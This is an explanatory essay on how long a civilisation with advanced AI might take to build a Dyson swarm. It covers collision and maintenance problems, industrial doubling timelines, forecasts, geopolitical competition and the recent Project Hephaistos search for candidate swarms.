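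These times assume random orbits, collisions at full orbital speed, and collectors slightly tougher than today's satellites, which break apart at impact speeds of about 0.3 kilometres per second. Stronger materials would help, but Lacki estimates that nothing held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much above 11 kilometres per second. Thin foils might resist small debris better than the model predicts, because a grain could pass through and leave only a small hole. Two foils that collided face to face at orbital speed would still destroy each other.

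A sensible builder would avoid random orbits. Lacki prefers a set of circular belts, each slightly larger than the last and tilted at a slightly different angle. Neighbouring belts then move in nearly the same direction, and they never cross as long as they stay circular. But two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun always cross unless they lie in the same plane, so each tilt needs its own distance from the Sun. A dense swarm may need more belts than will fit, and its collectors would then have to pass through gaps between collectors in other belts.

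Even well-ordered belts would not last forever without maintenance. Jupiter's gravity slowly stretches circular orbits tilted more than 39 degrees from Jupiter's orbit, until they cross the orbits of other collectors. Lacki estimates that this would destroy an abandoned swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years. The same formula gives about 600,000 years for the disturbance to develop at Mercury's distance. Uneven heating can also push collectors off course, because a surface that radiates more heat in one direction is pushed slightly in the other.

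Hovering foils, called statites, avoid high-speed crossings because they stay still. But they depend on an exact balance between the Sun's gravity and the pressure of its light, and the Sun is slowly growing brighter. Lacki estimates that unattended statites would drift out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

A cascade would also waste the material, because sunlight can push fragments out of the solar system once they are about a thousandth of a millimetre across or smaller. The owners could not rebuild the swarm from this dust, but a planet that had lost only 1 or 2 percent of its mass could easily supply the material for another.

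### What it takes to keep a swarm in order

Collectors need little force to correct the slow effects of gravity. Lacki calculates that sunlight can change the speed of a collector at the Earth's distance by 140 metres per second every thousand years, even if it weighs a tonne per square metre. Making a slightly stretched orbit circular again takes a speed change of about 300 metres per second, and Jupiter's gravity takes tens of thousands of years to stretch an orbit that much. Collectors could therefore steer without propellant by tilting, though they would lose a little power. Lacki also suggests that collectors passing close together could connect with tethers and fling each other onto better courses.

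Lighter collectors can steer far more quickly. At Mercury's distance, sunlight can change the speed of Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92-kilogram collector by up to 240 metres per second in a year. With a day's warning, it could move almost 30 kilometres out of the way, which is plenty if the collectors are a kilometre across and can track one another's positions.

It would be harder to deal with collectors that stop working. If each had an area of one square kilometre and lasted a century, a full swarm would have 4 × 10^16 of them, and about 13 million would fail every second. In a swarm with crossing orbits, a failed collector would meet another about every two weeks, so working collectors would have to avoid it until a repair craft arrived. The control system would have to track every collector and large fragment, predict close approaches and coordinate billions of manoeuvres. It would also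 have to keep working through solar storms and software faults, because a densely packed swarm could be destroyed within hours or days if every collector lost the ability to steer.

This should not delay construction much. A swarm that catches a millionth of the Sun's light would already supply far more power than humanity uses, and it could drift without control for centuries. Collisions become urgent only when the swarm catches around a thousandth of the light, about ten doublings before completion. By then the builders would need a working traffic system, and its tracking and repair equipment would have to double along with the collectors. If collectors lasted a century, about 1 percent of the swarm's mass would have to be replaced each year. That would be a small share of the output of an industry that had built most of the swarm in the last few years of construction.

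## How soon after transformative AI could a civilisation reach Kardashev type II?

Once AI can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, including controlling robots, a complete swarm might take about fifteen years, eighty years or well over a century. All three figures follow from plausible assumptions, which differ in how fast industry doubles and whether something slows it near the end. In every case, industry first has to build enough robots to replace human manual labour, then grow to the Earth's limits, and then start again in space.

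### From the first robots to the limits of the Earth

Robots would be scarce at first, so people would do much of the physical work. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the independent researcher Carl Shulman imagines untrained workers wearing headsets through which AI tells them what to do with their hands. They would convert existing factories to making robots, much as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. The world's car makers produce over 60 million cars a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year.

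Forethought estimates the total gain from AI-directed human labour at about tenfold. Workers might be twice as productive, companies might be three times as well run, and twice as many people might do manual work.

Binder's slow start, in which the first two doublings of electricity take about six years, is a better guide to this stage because more labour would not raise the power supply by the same factor. His model produces far fewer robots than Shulman's billion a year, but power plants limit growth more than robots do.

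After about eight doublings, industry would use 6 × 10^15 watts, as much as solar panels covering all the land could supply. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman supposes that people could harvest 5 or 10 percent of the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reaching the Earth, which would allow one or two more doublings. Industry might also stall before either limit. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that chips could become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, even if they don't limit the first.

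People would probably not want panels on every field and forest. But covering only a tenth of the land would hardly change the date if industry could grow as fast in space as on Earth, because it would leave just three more doublings to complete in space.

### How much industry has to start again in space

After eight doublings on Earth, about 36 remain. This count assumes that industry in space starts out as large as industry on Earth, but it would start smaller because Earth can launch only a small part of its industry.

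Suppose that delivering a kilogram to the Moon or Mercury takes 2 billion joules, about thirty times the minimum energy needed to leave the Earth. With 1 percent of 6 × 10^15 watts, launchers could deliver about a billion tonnes of equipment in a year. If this equipment ran on 17 watts per kilogram, like NASA's lunar factory, it would use 1.6 × 10^13 watts, slightly less than humanity uses now. Industry in space would then need about 44 doublings to reach type II, instead of 36. Starting from NASA's 100-tonne factory, it would need about 67.

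The seed's launch date matters surprisingly little. If industry doubles at the same speed on Earth and in space, a seed sent one doubling earlier is half as large but has time to double once more. Waiting causes a serious delay only once industry on Earth has run out of room to grow. Until then, builders could use the time to design and test the seed, if growth on Earth lasts long enough.

### Three ways the growth could go

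In the first illustration, industry doubles every 18 months throughout. This doubling time is between Binder's figure of one year, which assumes everything is reinvested, and the roughly two years that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for moderate saving rates.

In the second case, the first three doublings take a year each, and the doubling time then halves after every three doublings until it reaches one month. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a one-month doubling time for energy "looks like something we would get to", and Binder's analysis of energy payback also allows a doubling time that short.

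The third illustration starts the same way, but waste heat on Mercury then limits how fast launchers can lift material. The collectors weigh 0.1 kilograms per square metre, the receivers and launchers are each 90 percent efficient, and the surface can be no hotter than 1,000 K.

| Stage | Doublings | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Accelerating growth, then a heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
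| From today's power use to the Earth's limit | 8 | 12 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| From there to a millionth of the Sun's output | 16 | 24 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| From a millionth to the whole output | 20 | 30 years | 1.7 years | 133 years |
| Total | 44 | 66 years | 8 years | 140 years |

All three totals leave out the slow start and the time needed to rebuild in space. With steady growth, Binder's slow start adds about three years, because the first two doublings take six years instead of three. Starting again from a billion tonnes of equipment in space adds about 13 more years. The swarm would then be complete about 82 years after transformative AI.

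The same delays matter proportionally more when growth accelerates. The slow start adds four years. Rebuilding in space adds less than a year if the space industry can double every month from the start, but about five years if it has to begin at one doubling a year and relearn how to grow faster. Growth on Earth may also be too fast to allow full testing of the seed, and watching one generation of machines build the next might add another year. Together, these delays raise the estimate from eight years to between 14 and 18.

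Monthly doubling in space also requires fast transport. In the growth equation for the Mercury project, Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors can double every month only if material is in use within four months of launch. For collectors of 0.1 kilograms per square metre, the limit is nine months. Spreading collectors around Mercury's orbit takes about three months, which would leave some time to make them. Mines, refineries and factories would also have to double every month, which is harder.

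In the third illustration, the heat limit takes effect when the swarm catches about a thousandth of the Sun's light. After that, the swarm grows by the same amount each year, so it catches a tenth of the light about 20 years after the start but needs another 120 years to catch the rest. Equipment that could work at 2,000 K would cut the total to about 16 years. The lightest foil that could still catch the light would save even more time, since lifting the material for it would take only about a year at 1,000 K. Builders could also use asteroids, which shed heat far more easily.

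Incomplete closure would be a much harder limit. If 1 percent of the collectors' mass still had to come from Earth, and Earth could send a billion tonnes a year, a swarm of 0.1 kilograms per square metre would take about 40 million years to build. Growth would instead pause until engineers could make the missing parts in space, so the delay would depend on how long that took. If a working chip plant on Mercury took ten years to develop, the swarm would be up to ten years late.

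### Which assumptions move the date most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the accelerating case, again without the delays at the start.

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| Only a tenth of the Sun's output is needed | 8 years |
| Industry in space starts a thousand times smaller | 9 years |
| Doubling time halves after every doubling | 5 years |
| Doubling time halves after every five doublings | 11 years |
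| First doubling takes two years instead of one | 14 years |
| Doubling time never falls below three months | 14 years |
| Doubling time never falls below six months | 24 years |
| Heat limits launches from Mercury to 1,000 K | 140 years |

The time to reach type II depends most on whether fast doubling lasts until the swarm is nearly complete, which in turn depends mainly on each collector's mass and where its material comes from. The second most important factor is the shortest doubling time industry can reach, since it applies to more than thirty doublings. The size of the seed and the exact definition of type II hardly matter.

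This makes the early years of an industrial explosion a poor guide to how long the rest would take. An industry that doubled every year on Earth might finish a swarm within a decade or so, or it might take more than a century, and its first eight doublings would look much the same in both cases.

### Forecasts of a few years

Some of the shortest estimates assume a doubling time and count the doublings. A forum commenter calculated that a million-tonne colony, doubling every month, could take Mercury apart in about four years. The arithmetic is right, because reaching the planet's mass takes about 47 doublings. But the estimate starts with a million tonnes of self-replicating equipment already in place and, as the commenter says, leaves out heat. They suggest that mining many cold asteroids might avoid this problem.

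The sources for Kurzgesagt's popular video *Dyson Sphere* contain a similar calculation from 2018. Growing a single collector of one square kilometre into a swarm takes about 60 doublings, so if each doubling takes a month, "we could be done in a decade". Sixty months is five years, so a decade leaves some room for delays. Both calculations assume monthly doubling without justification, so they are better read as illustrations of exponential growth than as forecasts.

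Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, as expecting that superhuman AI agents will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after a vast population of them begins inventing. The quotation does not mention a swarm, and building 10^22 square metres of a technology takes longer than inventing it. If Cotra is right, industry might reach its shortest doubling time almost at once. At one doubling a month, 44 doublings would take under four years.

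Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but objects that few people have worked out how hard the resulting technologies would be to develop, even for a huge number of AI workers. For a swarm, the biggest unknown is how hard it would be to develop the seed factory, which has to work unattended where no such factory has ever run.

A commenter on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion of when AI will transform the economy, calls "literal dyson spheres" quite plausible within five years of AGI if policy or coordination does not restrict growth. If the comment means complete spheres, five years is too short for Binder's slow start, in which the first two doublings alone take six years. Starting construction within five years seems much easier to believe.

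Shulman gives no date for a swarm. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the power the Earth could support without overheating, and that industry could reach that limit within a year if it multiplied as fast as fruit flies. The fruit-fly rate illustrates what biology shows to be possible. For robots built with recognisable technology, he expects a doubling time of under a year at first, falling to months later, which is close to the accelerating case.

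*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also estimates the room for growth without giving a date. They think solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, and solar power in space a billion times more than that. Together these are about 41 doublings, close to the 44 between humanity's present power use and the Sun's output. They set aside regulation and other human constraints, and call their essay a rough research note.

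### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect far slower growth. As of November 2025, 46 of them gave a 0.3 percent chance that a Dyson swarm would be under construction five years after AGI (will_aldred 2024, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*). On a related question, 28 people gave a median forecast of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year for humanity's energy use five years after AGI, about two and a half times today's (Metaculus 2024, *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?*). In an earlier snapshot of that question, forecasters gave a 0.4 percent chance that energy use would exceed 100 million terawatt-hours a year, 600 times today's.

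The forecasters' median reflects less scepticism than it seems to. If electricity takes four years to double and then two more to double again, it reaches 2.8 times its starting level after five years. The median is therefore close to what Binder's model predicts for the start of an industrial explosion, and it is little guide to the following decade.

Forecasters are also doubtful about the longer run. Metaculus' *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020) had a median answer of 2314 in early 2025, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 2103 and an 18 percent chance of one after the year 10,000. If energy use doubled every 18 months after transformative AI arrived, it would reach a millionth of the Sun's output in 36 years. The median forecast therefore implies that AI arrives very late, that growth is much slower, or that people choose not to use so much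 energy. The forecast is weak evidence, because only 63 people answered and forecasters have little reputation to gain from a prediction about the year 2314.

Forecasters have debated a smaller milestone, a thousandfold rise in energy use, in more detail. It takes ten doublings, which would last 15 years at a steady 18 months each, or a little over five years if growth accelerated. In November 2023, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues compared forecasts of this milestone. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected it in 2177, more than a century after the date he gave for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, expected a gap of only about four years.

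In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo explained that part of his four-year gap comes from the difference between tasks that AI could do and tasks it actually does. Replacing every worker in the real economy requires building sophisticated robots. If building them took two of the four years, the ten doublings would have to fit into the remaining two, at about ten weeks each.

Erdil's main reason was that he generally distrusted arguments that lead to wild conclusions. He thought one could tell equally compelling stories for and against a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years, and that he could not judge well between them. Kokotajlo answered that models and debate are a better guide to questions like this than how wild a conclusion seems. Erdil's caution is a good reason not to be confident in any of the dates here, but a weaker reason to settle on 2177, because arguments for slow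 growth would be just as open to that distrust.

The commenter Richard121 put the chance of energy use rising a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1 percent. Energy use has grown only tenfold in the past century and has never doubled in much less than 20 years. A medium or large power plant takes 5 to 10 years to build, and Richard121 doubted that AI could build a single plant much faster, although it could build more at once.

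The historical record is weak evidence because the number of workers limited growth throughout it. Construction time is a better objection. In Binder's one-industry model, if all new equipment took five years to start work instead of six months, the economy would double about every 2.9 years and grow a thousandfold in 29 years. Slow construction could make Richard121 right about the next 20 years, but it would not delay this growth for centuries. Solar farms and most factories take much less than five years to build.

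### What a short timeline would mean

The growth would happen in a very short part of history. Even if energy use doubled steadily every 18 months, it would rise as much in the first five years as it did in the past century, and 99.9 percent of the total increase would come in the last 15 years.

A small head start could lead to a very large difference in size. If two countries double their industry every month and one starts a year earlier, it stays about 4,000 times larger. When it has filled nearly all the space around the Sun, the other has about 0.02 percent as much industry. With a doubling time of 18 months, a year's head start makes the leader only 1.6 times as large. A small difference in growth rate also adds up. If one country doubles every 12 months and the other every 13, the first is about ten times larger after 44 years.

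A larger starting economy does not by itself increase a country's share of world industry. If every country grows equally fast, one that starts with 60 percent still has 60 percent at the end. Whether the race for space is winner-takes-all is a key uncertainty, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* If it is, a country with 60 percent of world output might seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. If it is not, space would let an already dominant country lock in its position but would not make a country dominant.

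One percent of the Sun's output is about 600 million times the power that solar panels covering all of Earth's land could supply. *How to make the future better* therefore warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. It proposes an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty, which governs what countries may do in space, forbids taking resources on a "seizers keepers" basis.

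Negotiations may be too slow for growth this fast. *How to make the future better* gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation created under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later and took another four, and those nine years are longer than all 44 doublings take in the accelerating case. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that governments would have to set up ways to monitor and regulate AI years in advance, and that rivals would find it easier to strike a deal before they knew who was ahead.

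Restraint by one country would probably not slow the growth for long. Shulman expects some governments to offer themselves as havens for new industry, because allowing it could make them a hundred times richer. Their success would put pressure on stricter countries to follow. An agreement among all the countries able to build a seed could slow the growth, and at first there might be few enough of them to reach one.

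Growth at this pace would have to end soon after the swarm was complete. A year after finishing its swarm, an industry that doubled every month would need the output of about 4,000 Suns. Fusing hydrogen from the giant planets might allow some further doublings, but beyond that, more power would have to come from other stars, and the nearest is more than four years away even at the speed of light.

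After t years, a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light could have reached every star within t light-years. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so their number is

N ≈ 0.004 × (4/3) π t³.

After a century, this gives about 17,000 stars, most of them much dimmer than the Sun. Even if each were as bright as the Sun and supplied its full power on the day the first machines arrived, the available power would double only 14 times in those hundred years. Because the number of stars grows with the cube of time, each further doubling takes 26 percent of the time elapsed since the expansion began. A doubling that starts after a century would take 26 years, and one that starts after a thousand years would take 260.

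## How much weight can these estimates bear?

A forecast that a swarm will be complete fifteen or eighty years after transformative AI combines three claims: that physics allows the project, that engineers with advanced AI could finish it in that time, and that someone would choose to build it. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people often treat a calculation about energy and mass as a prediction. Doubt about any of the claims lowers the chance that the forecast is right. If there is a 95 percent chance that physics allows a swarm, a 50 percent chance that engineers could then finish it by a given date, and a 50 percent chance that anyone able to build it would do so, the chance of a swarm by that date is about 24 percent. Becoming certain about the physics would raise it only to 25 percent.

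### Designing what nobody can build yet

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering and cite Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) for it. It means looking for techniques that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly reach. A diagram they borrow from Drexler shows today's techniques far inside the physical limits, and exploratory engineering covers the space in between. A design of this kind only has to work, so it can be heavy, slow and wasteful.

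They admit that checking a design against physics is much easier than estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build it. To argue that their designs are plausible as well as physically possible, they assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that any task people can perform can be automated.

Both assumptions are reasonable given enough time. Living cells show that matter can copy itself, and progress in AI has made full automation more plausible than it was in 2013. But nothing in nature copies itself from dry rock in a vacuum, and neither assumption specifies when the technology will be available.

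In a 2012 lecture described in Pomeroy's *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, Armstrong also argued that scale is not "an insurmountable barrier", because taking a planet apart is like taking an asteroid apart again and again. The comparison holds for digging, but cooling is much harder on Mercury than on the same mass of asteroids.

### Do alternative routes make the plan robust?

A plan that needs many new technologies is fragile if each of them has to work. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that their plan depends on a chain of new technologies, but argue that most of the links have "alternative pathways" and that this makes the whole plan robust.

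The arithmetic partly supports these estimates. Suppose a swarm needs six new technologies, and the only known route to each has a 70 percent chance of working. The chance that all six work is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. With a second, independent route to each that has the same odds, the chance rises to 57 percent, and with a third to 85 percent.

The assumption that the routes to each technology are independent is weak. If each of the six technologies also has a 10 percent chance of meeting an obstacle that blocks every route to it, the chance of success can't exceed 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, however many routes there are. For example, mass drivers and spinning cables could both lift rock off Mercury, but electrical losses in either would heat the surface. Asteroids are a better alternative because they avoid most of the heating problem.

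Some parts of these plans have more alternatives than others. Collectors could be heavy plates, plastic film or foil, and could use solar cells or heat engines. But every fast plan needs industry that copies itself without human labour. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest programmed cells or modified animal brains as other ways to achieve this. These alternatives make it more likely that some form of self-replication is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a factory built from living cells could supply a mine on Mercury.

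Alternative routes also take time. If engineers spend ten years on a launcher before finding that it overheats, work on the backup starts ten years late, unless they were developing both at once. Having alternatives therefore supports the claim that a civilisation could build this eventually much more strongly than it supports any particular date.

### How hard is the development?

Epoch AI calls the difficulty of developing particular technologies the missing half of debates about AI's future. Forecasts of economic growth are no substitute for estimates of that difficulty, because even if we knew that output had risen a hundredfold, we would not know whether anyone could build an interstellar probe.

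The essay proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, specify the number of AI workers, their thinking speed and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. It suggests assuming something weaker than superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts, to address the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If these AIs could develop the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, people would at least know which extra abilities they were arguing about.

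For a swarm, the obvious technology to study is the seed factory. Suppose it needs 20 years of design work at human speed and five years of tests that must run one after another. AI that designs a hundred times faster would cut the total from 25 years to 5.2, and even faster design could save at most another 0.2 years. These figures are invented, but nobody has published good ones.

### The record of exploratory engineering

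Epoch AI gives two examples of successful predictions. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world through three satellites at fixed points above the equator, about 19 years before anyone did it.

Tsiolkovsky's case shows why the method can work. To reach a speed v, a rocket with exhaust speed u must start with e^(v/u) times its final mass. Leaving the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, typical of modern hydrogen engines, each tonne that escapes needs about 13 tonnes at launch. At 2 kilometres per second, which is generous for gunpowder, it needs 270 tonnes. The calculation depends on a few quantities that chemists could already measure at the time. A swarm's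 energy budget also depends on a few measurable quantities, but the time it takes to build a chip plant on Mercury does not.

Epoch AI says it chose these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look far worse if it included all the failed attempts. One failure was Project Orion, a spaceship propelled by atomic bombs, which Freeman Dyson began working on in 1958. In Glass Bead's *The Way of the Pacific*, he recalls that the designers planned to fly to Mars and Saturn's moon Enceladus themselves and record their findings in notebooks. The project lasted seven years but had a serious chance for only about one. By the time of the interview, Dyson considered it "completely absurd", because instruments had become so small that nobody would know what to do with a thousand tonnes of payload.

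Orion failed because its purpose disappeared, not because someone found an error in its physics. The same could happen to a swarm if, for example, its builders found a more convenient source of energy. Dyson told Nadis (2020), in *Freeman Dyson on Human Space Settlement*, that at twenty he had expected nuclear energy to matter more than computers, rockets or DNA. He concluded that "technology is unpredictable".

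Self-replicating machinery is a more worrying case, because four decades after NASA's engineers designed a self-replicating factory, nobody had built one like it. And 21 years after *Nanosystems*, Armstrong and Sandberg knew of no engineering pathway to the smallest molecular assembler they discussed. These cases show that a detailed design can go unbuilt for decades, but not that the machines are impossible, since nobody made a large, sustained attempt to build them.

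A few hand-picked successes and failures cannot give a success rate. A more informative study would take every serious design from some past decade and record how many worked and how long they took. Even Epoch AI describes the method as a way to show that a plausible pathway exists, "rather than saying when exactly" the technology will arrive.

### From possible to likely

Sandberg's main worry about building a swarm is scheduling how many of each machine to build at each moment. Suppose refineries take three months to build and industry doubles every month. Planners then have to prepare for eight times today's demand. If doubling takes 10 percent longer than expected, demand will be only 6.6 times today's, and about a sixth of the refineries will stand idle. If growth is faster than expected, there will be too few refineries, and everything that depends on them will be delayed.

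One such error is tolerable, but a swarm would need thousands of kinds of machine, and a shortage of one can idle many others. AI would probably be much better than people at this planning, but it would still need to know how long each machine takes to build and how often it breaks down. New machines on Mercury would have no such records. Poor scheduling wouldn't make a swarm impossible, but it could easily make the doubling time longer than the engineering requires.

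The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview complained that Binder says little about how likely an industrial explosion is. The complaint seems fair, because Binder assumes full automation and heavy reinvestment without estimating the probability of either.

Still, showing that an industrial explosion is possible should change some people's forecasts. Anyone who doubted it because factories take too long to reproduce their own value has lost most of that reason, but Binder's calculations have almost no bearing on whether governments would forbid it or whether robots will remain clumsy.

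### Who would want a whole swarm?

Ordinary consumption is a weak reason to build a full swarm. If everyone alive used a thousand times as much energy as they do now, humanity would need only about one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output. A civilisation that built one would have to want the rest for something else, such as enormous amounts of computing, a vastly larger population or an advantage over rivals.

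Competition is the strongest of these motives because it can push people to grow even if they would prefer not to. Armstrong and Sandberg make a related argument about colonising other galaxies. Some group within an advanced civilisation would probably want to spread its values, escape its rulers or guard against disaster, and others might expand only to stop someone else from getting there first. Explanations in which such civilisations stay at home usually assume that everyone in them agrees to stay.

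But their argument gives less reason to build a complete swarm than it may seem to. Their small probes need as much energy as the sun puts out in six hours, and a group willing to spend a century collecting it would have to catch only about seven millionths of the sunlight. A swarm of that size could satisfy most of the motives they list.

One determined group is enough to start a swarm, but a single dominant power may be able to prevent it. Stopping a swarm would be easiest early on, while it is a single mine that still depends on parts from Earth. After a few years of rapid growth, its owners might be stronger than anyone who objected.

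The law gives governments some grounds to intervene. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. But a US law of 2015 lets American companies own what they extract. Nobody has tested whether a company may mine a planet until nothing is left, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise of free access for all countries. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice. The major powers could therefore use the law to delay a swarm, but it would probably not stop a country determined to build one.

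Competition can also fade. In Ghodsee's *In Memoriam*, a 2007 interview, Dyson blames the lack of space colonies largely on "a loss of will" after the Soviet Union had lost the race to the Moon. Unlike the Moon landings, a swarm would supply useful power from the start, so its builders would need a rival less to keep them going. But if one country or alliance won the race for space outright, it could stop without being overtaken.

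Some people will object to destroying planets because they value the planets themselves. This objection is fairly easy to meet, since foil collectors would need only a small part of the asteroid belt. Preserving the Earth's sunlight is a more serious constraint, because a complete swarm would need gaps and heat shields to keep the planet habitable. Stopping at 3 percent of the Sun's output would avoid most of this difficulty and give up only about five of the 44 doublings.

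Dyson was in no hurry to surround the Sun. When Nadis asked whether humanity should try to become a type II civilisation, he answered, "You always have a choice." He preferred many small expeditions to one huge construction, and took Polynesian voyagers as his model. But he also told Glass Bead that the universe was "sort of boring the way it is now", and agreed that people have a responsibility to transform it.

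### Was the Dyson sphere a joke?

Some people dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that Dyson never meant it seriously. His own remarks give that claim some support. Wikipedia's article on Dyson spheres quotes a 2003 interview in which he called his 1960 paper "a little joke". In a 2018 interview, which Farber (2018) forwarded to a mailing list as *Time to Speak About the Gods??*, he said of the sphere, "it's a joke actually."

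In the 2018 interview, however, Dyson was talking about the solid ball that science fiction writers had turned his "artificial biosphere" into. A moment later he called the search for infrared radiation "a serious proposal", the same words he had used to Ghodsee in 2007. In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, recorded in 1998, he said that "the idea was a good one" and that he had described taking planets apart without advocating it.

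Dyson was serious about the search but found the popular image of the sphere funny. He told Glass Bead that he wasn't interested in the structure's engineering at the time. His name therefore lends little support to any construction date, though his jokes aren't evidence against one either.

### What searches have found

If swarms are quick to build, other civilisations may have built some, and astronomers could look for their waste heat. The IRAS satellite made the first infrared survey of the sky in the 1980s and found millions of warm objects. Nearly all were natural, mostly young stars still surrounded by dust, and Dyson eventually told Glass Bead that infrared was "not a good way to look for aliens".

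Other signals have been misleading too. In 2015, astronomers reported that the star KIC 8462852 sometimes dimmed by up to 22 percent, and some suggested a Dyson sphere as the cause. According to Howell's *'Dyson sphere' legacy* (2020), later observations showed that whatever passed in front of the star blocked more blue light than red. Fine dust does that, while a solid collector would block all colours equally.

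The most thorough recent search, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. It compared each star's visible light, measured by the Gaia satellite, with its infrared light, measured by the WISE satellite and a ground-based survey. Seven small red stars gave off too much infrared for their type and showed no obvious signs of youth. Partial swarms at 100 to 275 K that caught 7 to 17 percent of the starlight would fit the data.

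In a follow-up paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars and found that all ten were otherwise ordinary. Young stars with dusty discs were therefore an unlikely explanation. The remaining suspects were galaxies far behind the stars, which WISE could not separate from them because its images are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

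In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for such galaxies by checking whether the infrared light came from the star's exact position. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then reported on two of the stars using the far sharper James Webb Space Telescope. The table shows the status of the ten candidates in July 2026.

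| Candidates | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy, and the excess infrared comes from its direction |
| B and C | Strong: the infrared or deeper images point to another object beside the star |
| A | Suggestive: there is a radio source close by |
| H and J | Marginal |
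| F and I | No clear sign so far |

Candidate D turned out to be a galaxy even though the check of its position had found nothing wrong, so candidates F and I could easily be galaxies as well. Webb found no sign of excess infrared from the stars D and E themselves.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original search underestimated how many stars would have a galaxy behind them by chance. The original estimate multiplied the chance of such an alignment, about 1 in 80,000, by only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But some of those stars were in the group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is probably too many, since other checks would have caught some of them, but it is more than enough to explain every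 candidate.

### Why an empty sky cannot settle the question

If every candidate turns out to be natural, and the search could have detected any partial swarm of this kind, then fewer than one star in 1.7 million has one, with 95 percent confidence. The real limit is weaker because the search also excluded many stars for other reasons.

It was also a poor test for fast builders. An industry that doubled every 18 months would go from catching a tenth of its star's light to catching all of it in five years, so astronomers would be very unlikely to see it happen. The partial swarms a survey might find are those whose builders stopped early. A complete swarm would hide its star, so any search that began with Gaia's catalogue of visible stars would miss it.

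The number of swarms depends on how many stars have had civilisations, how many of those civilisations could build a swarm, how many wanted to, and how long the swarms last. Even a perfect search that found none would show only that the product of these numbers is small, not which of them makes it small.

How much a failed search for swarms tells us depends on how common we expected civilisations to be. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that swarms are easy, so that every civilisation soon builds a visible one, or so hard that none does. They also give even odds to civilisations arising around one star in a thousand or one in a billion. If a perfect search of 5 million stars found no swarms, the probability that swarms are easy would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. If they had started out 90 percent sure of the one-in-a-billion figure, it would fall only to 47 percent. Finding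 no swarms is therefore some evidence that they are hard to build or unpopular, but weak evidence for anyone who already expected few civilisations.

The absence of aliens could also count against the premise that expansion is easy. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that technology is more limited than they assumed, but point out that the limit would have to stop every species that ever tried to expand. That is a demanding requirement, though a real physical limit would meet it.

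Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses Lacki's work on abandoned swarms, suggests that civilisations are separated from us in time as well as in space, so a search could also miss builders whose swarms no longer exist. If a swarm lasts 300,000 years before its fragments destroy it, it exists for only about 1/30,000 of a ten-billion-year period. In that case, even if a perfect search of 5 million stars found nothing, about one star in fifty could still have had a swarm at some time.

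Other builders might never have made anything large enough to see. A swarm just big enough to power intergalactic probes over a century would be about 10,000 times fainter than the candidate partial swarms reported by Project Hephaistos.
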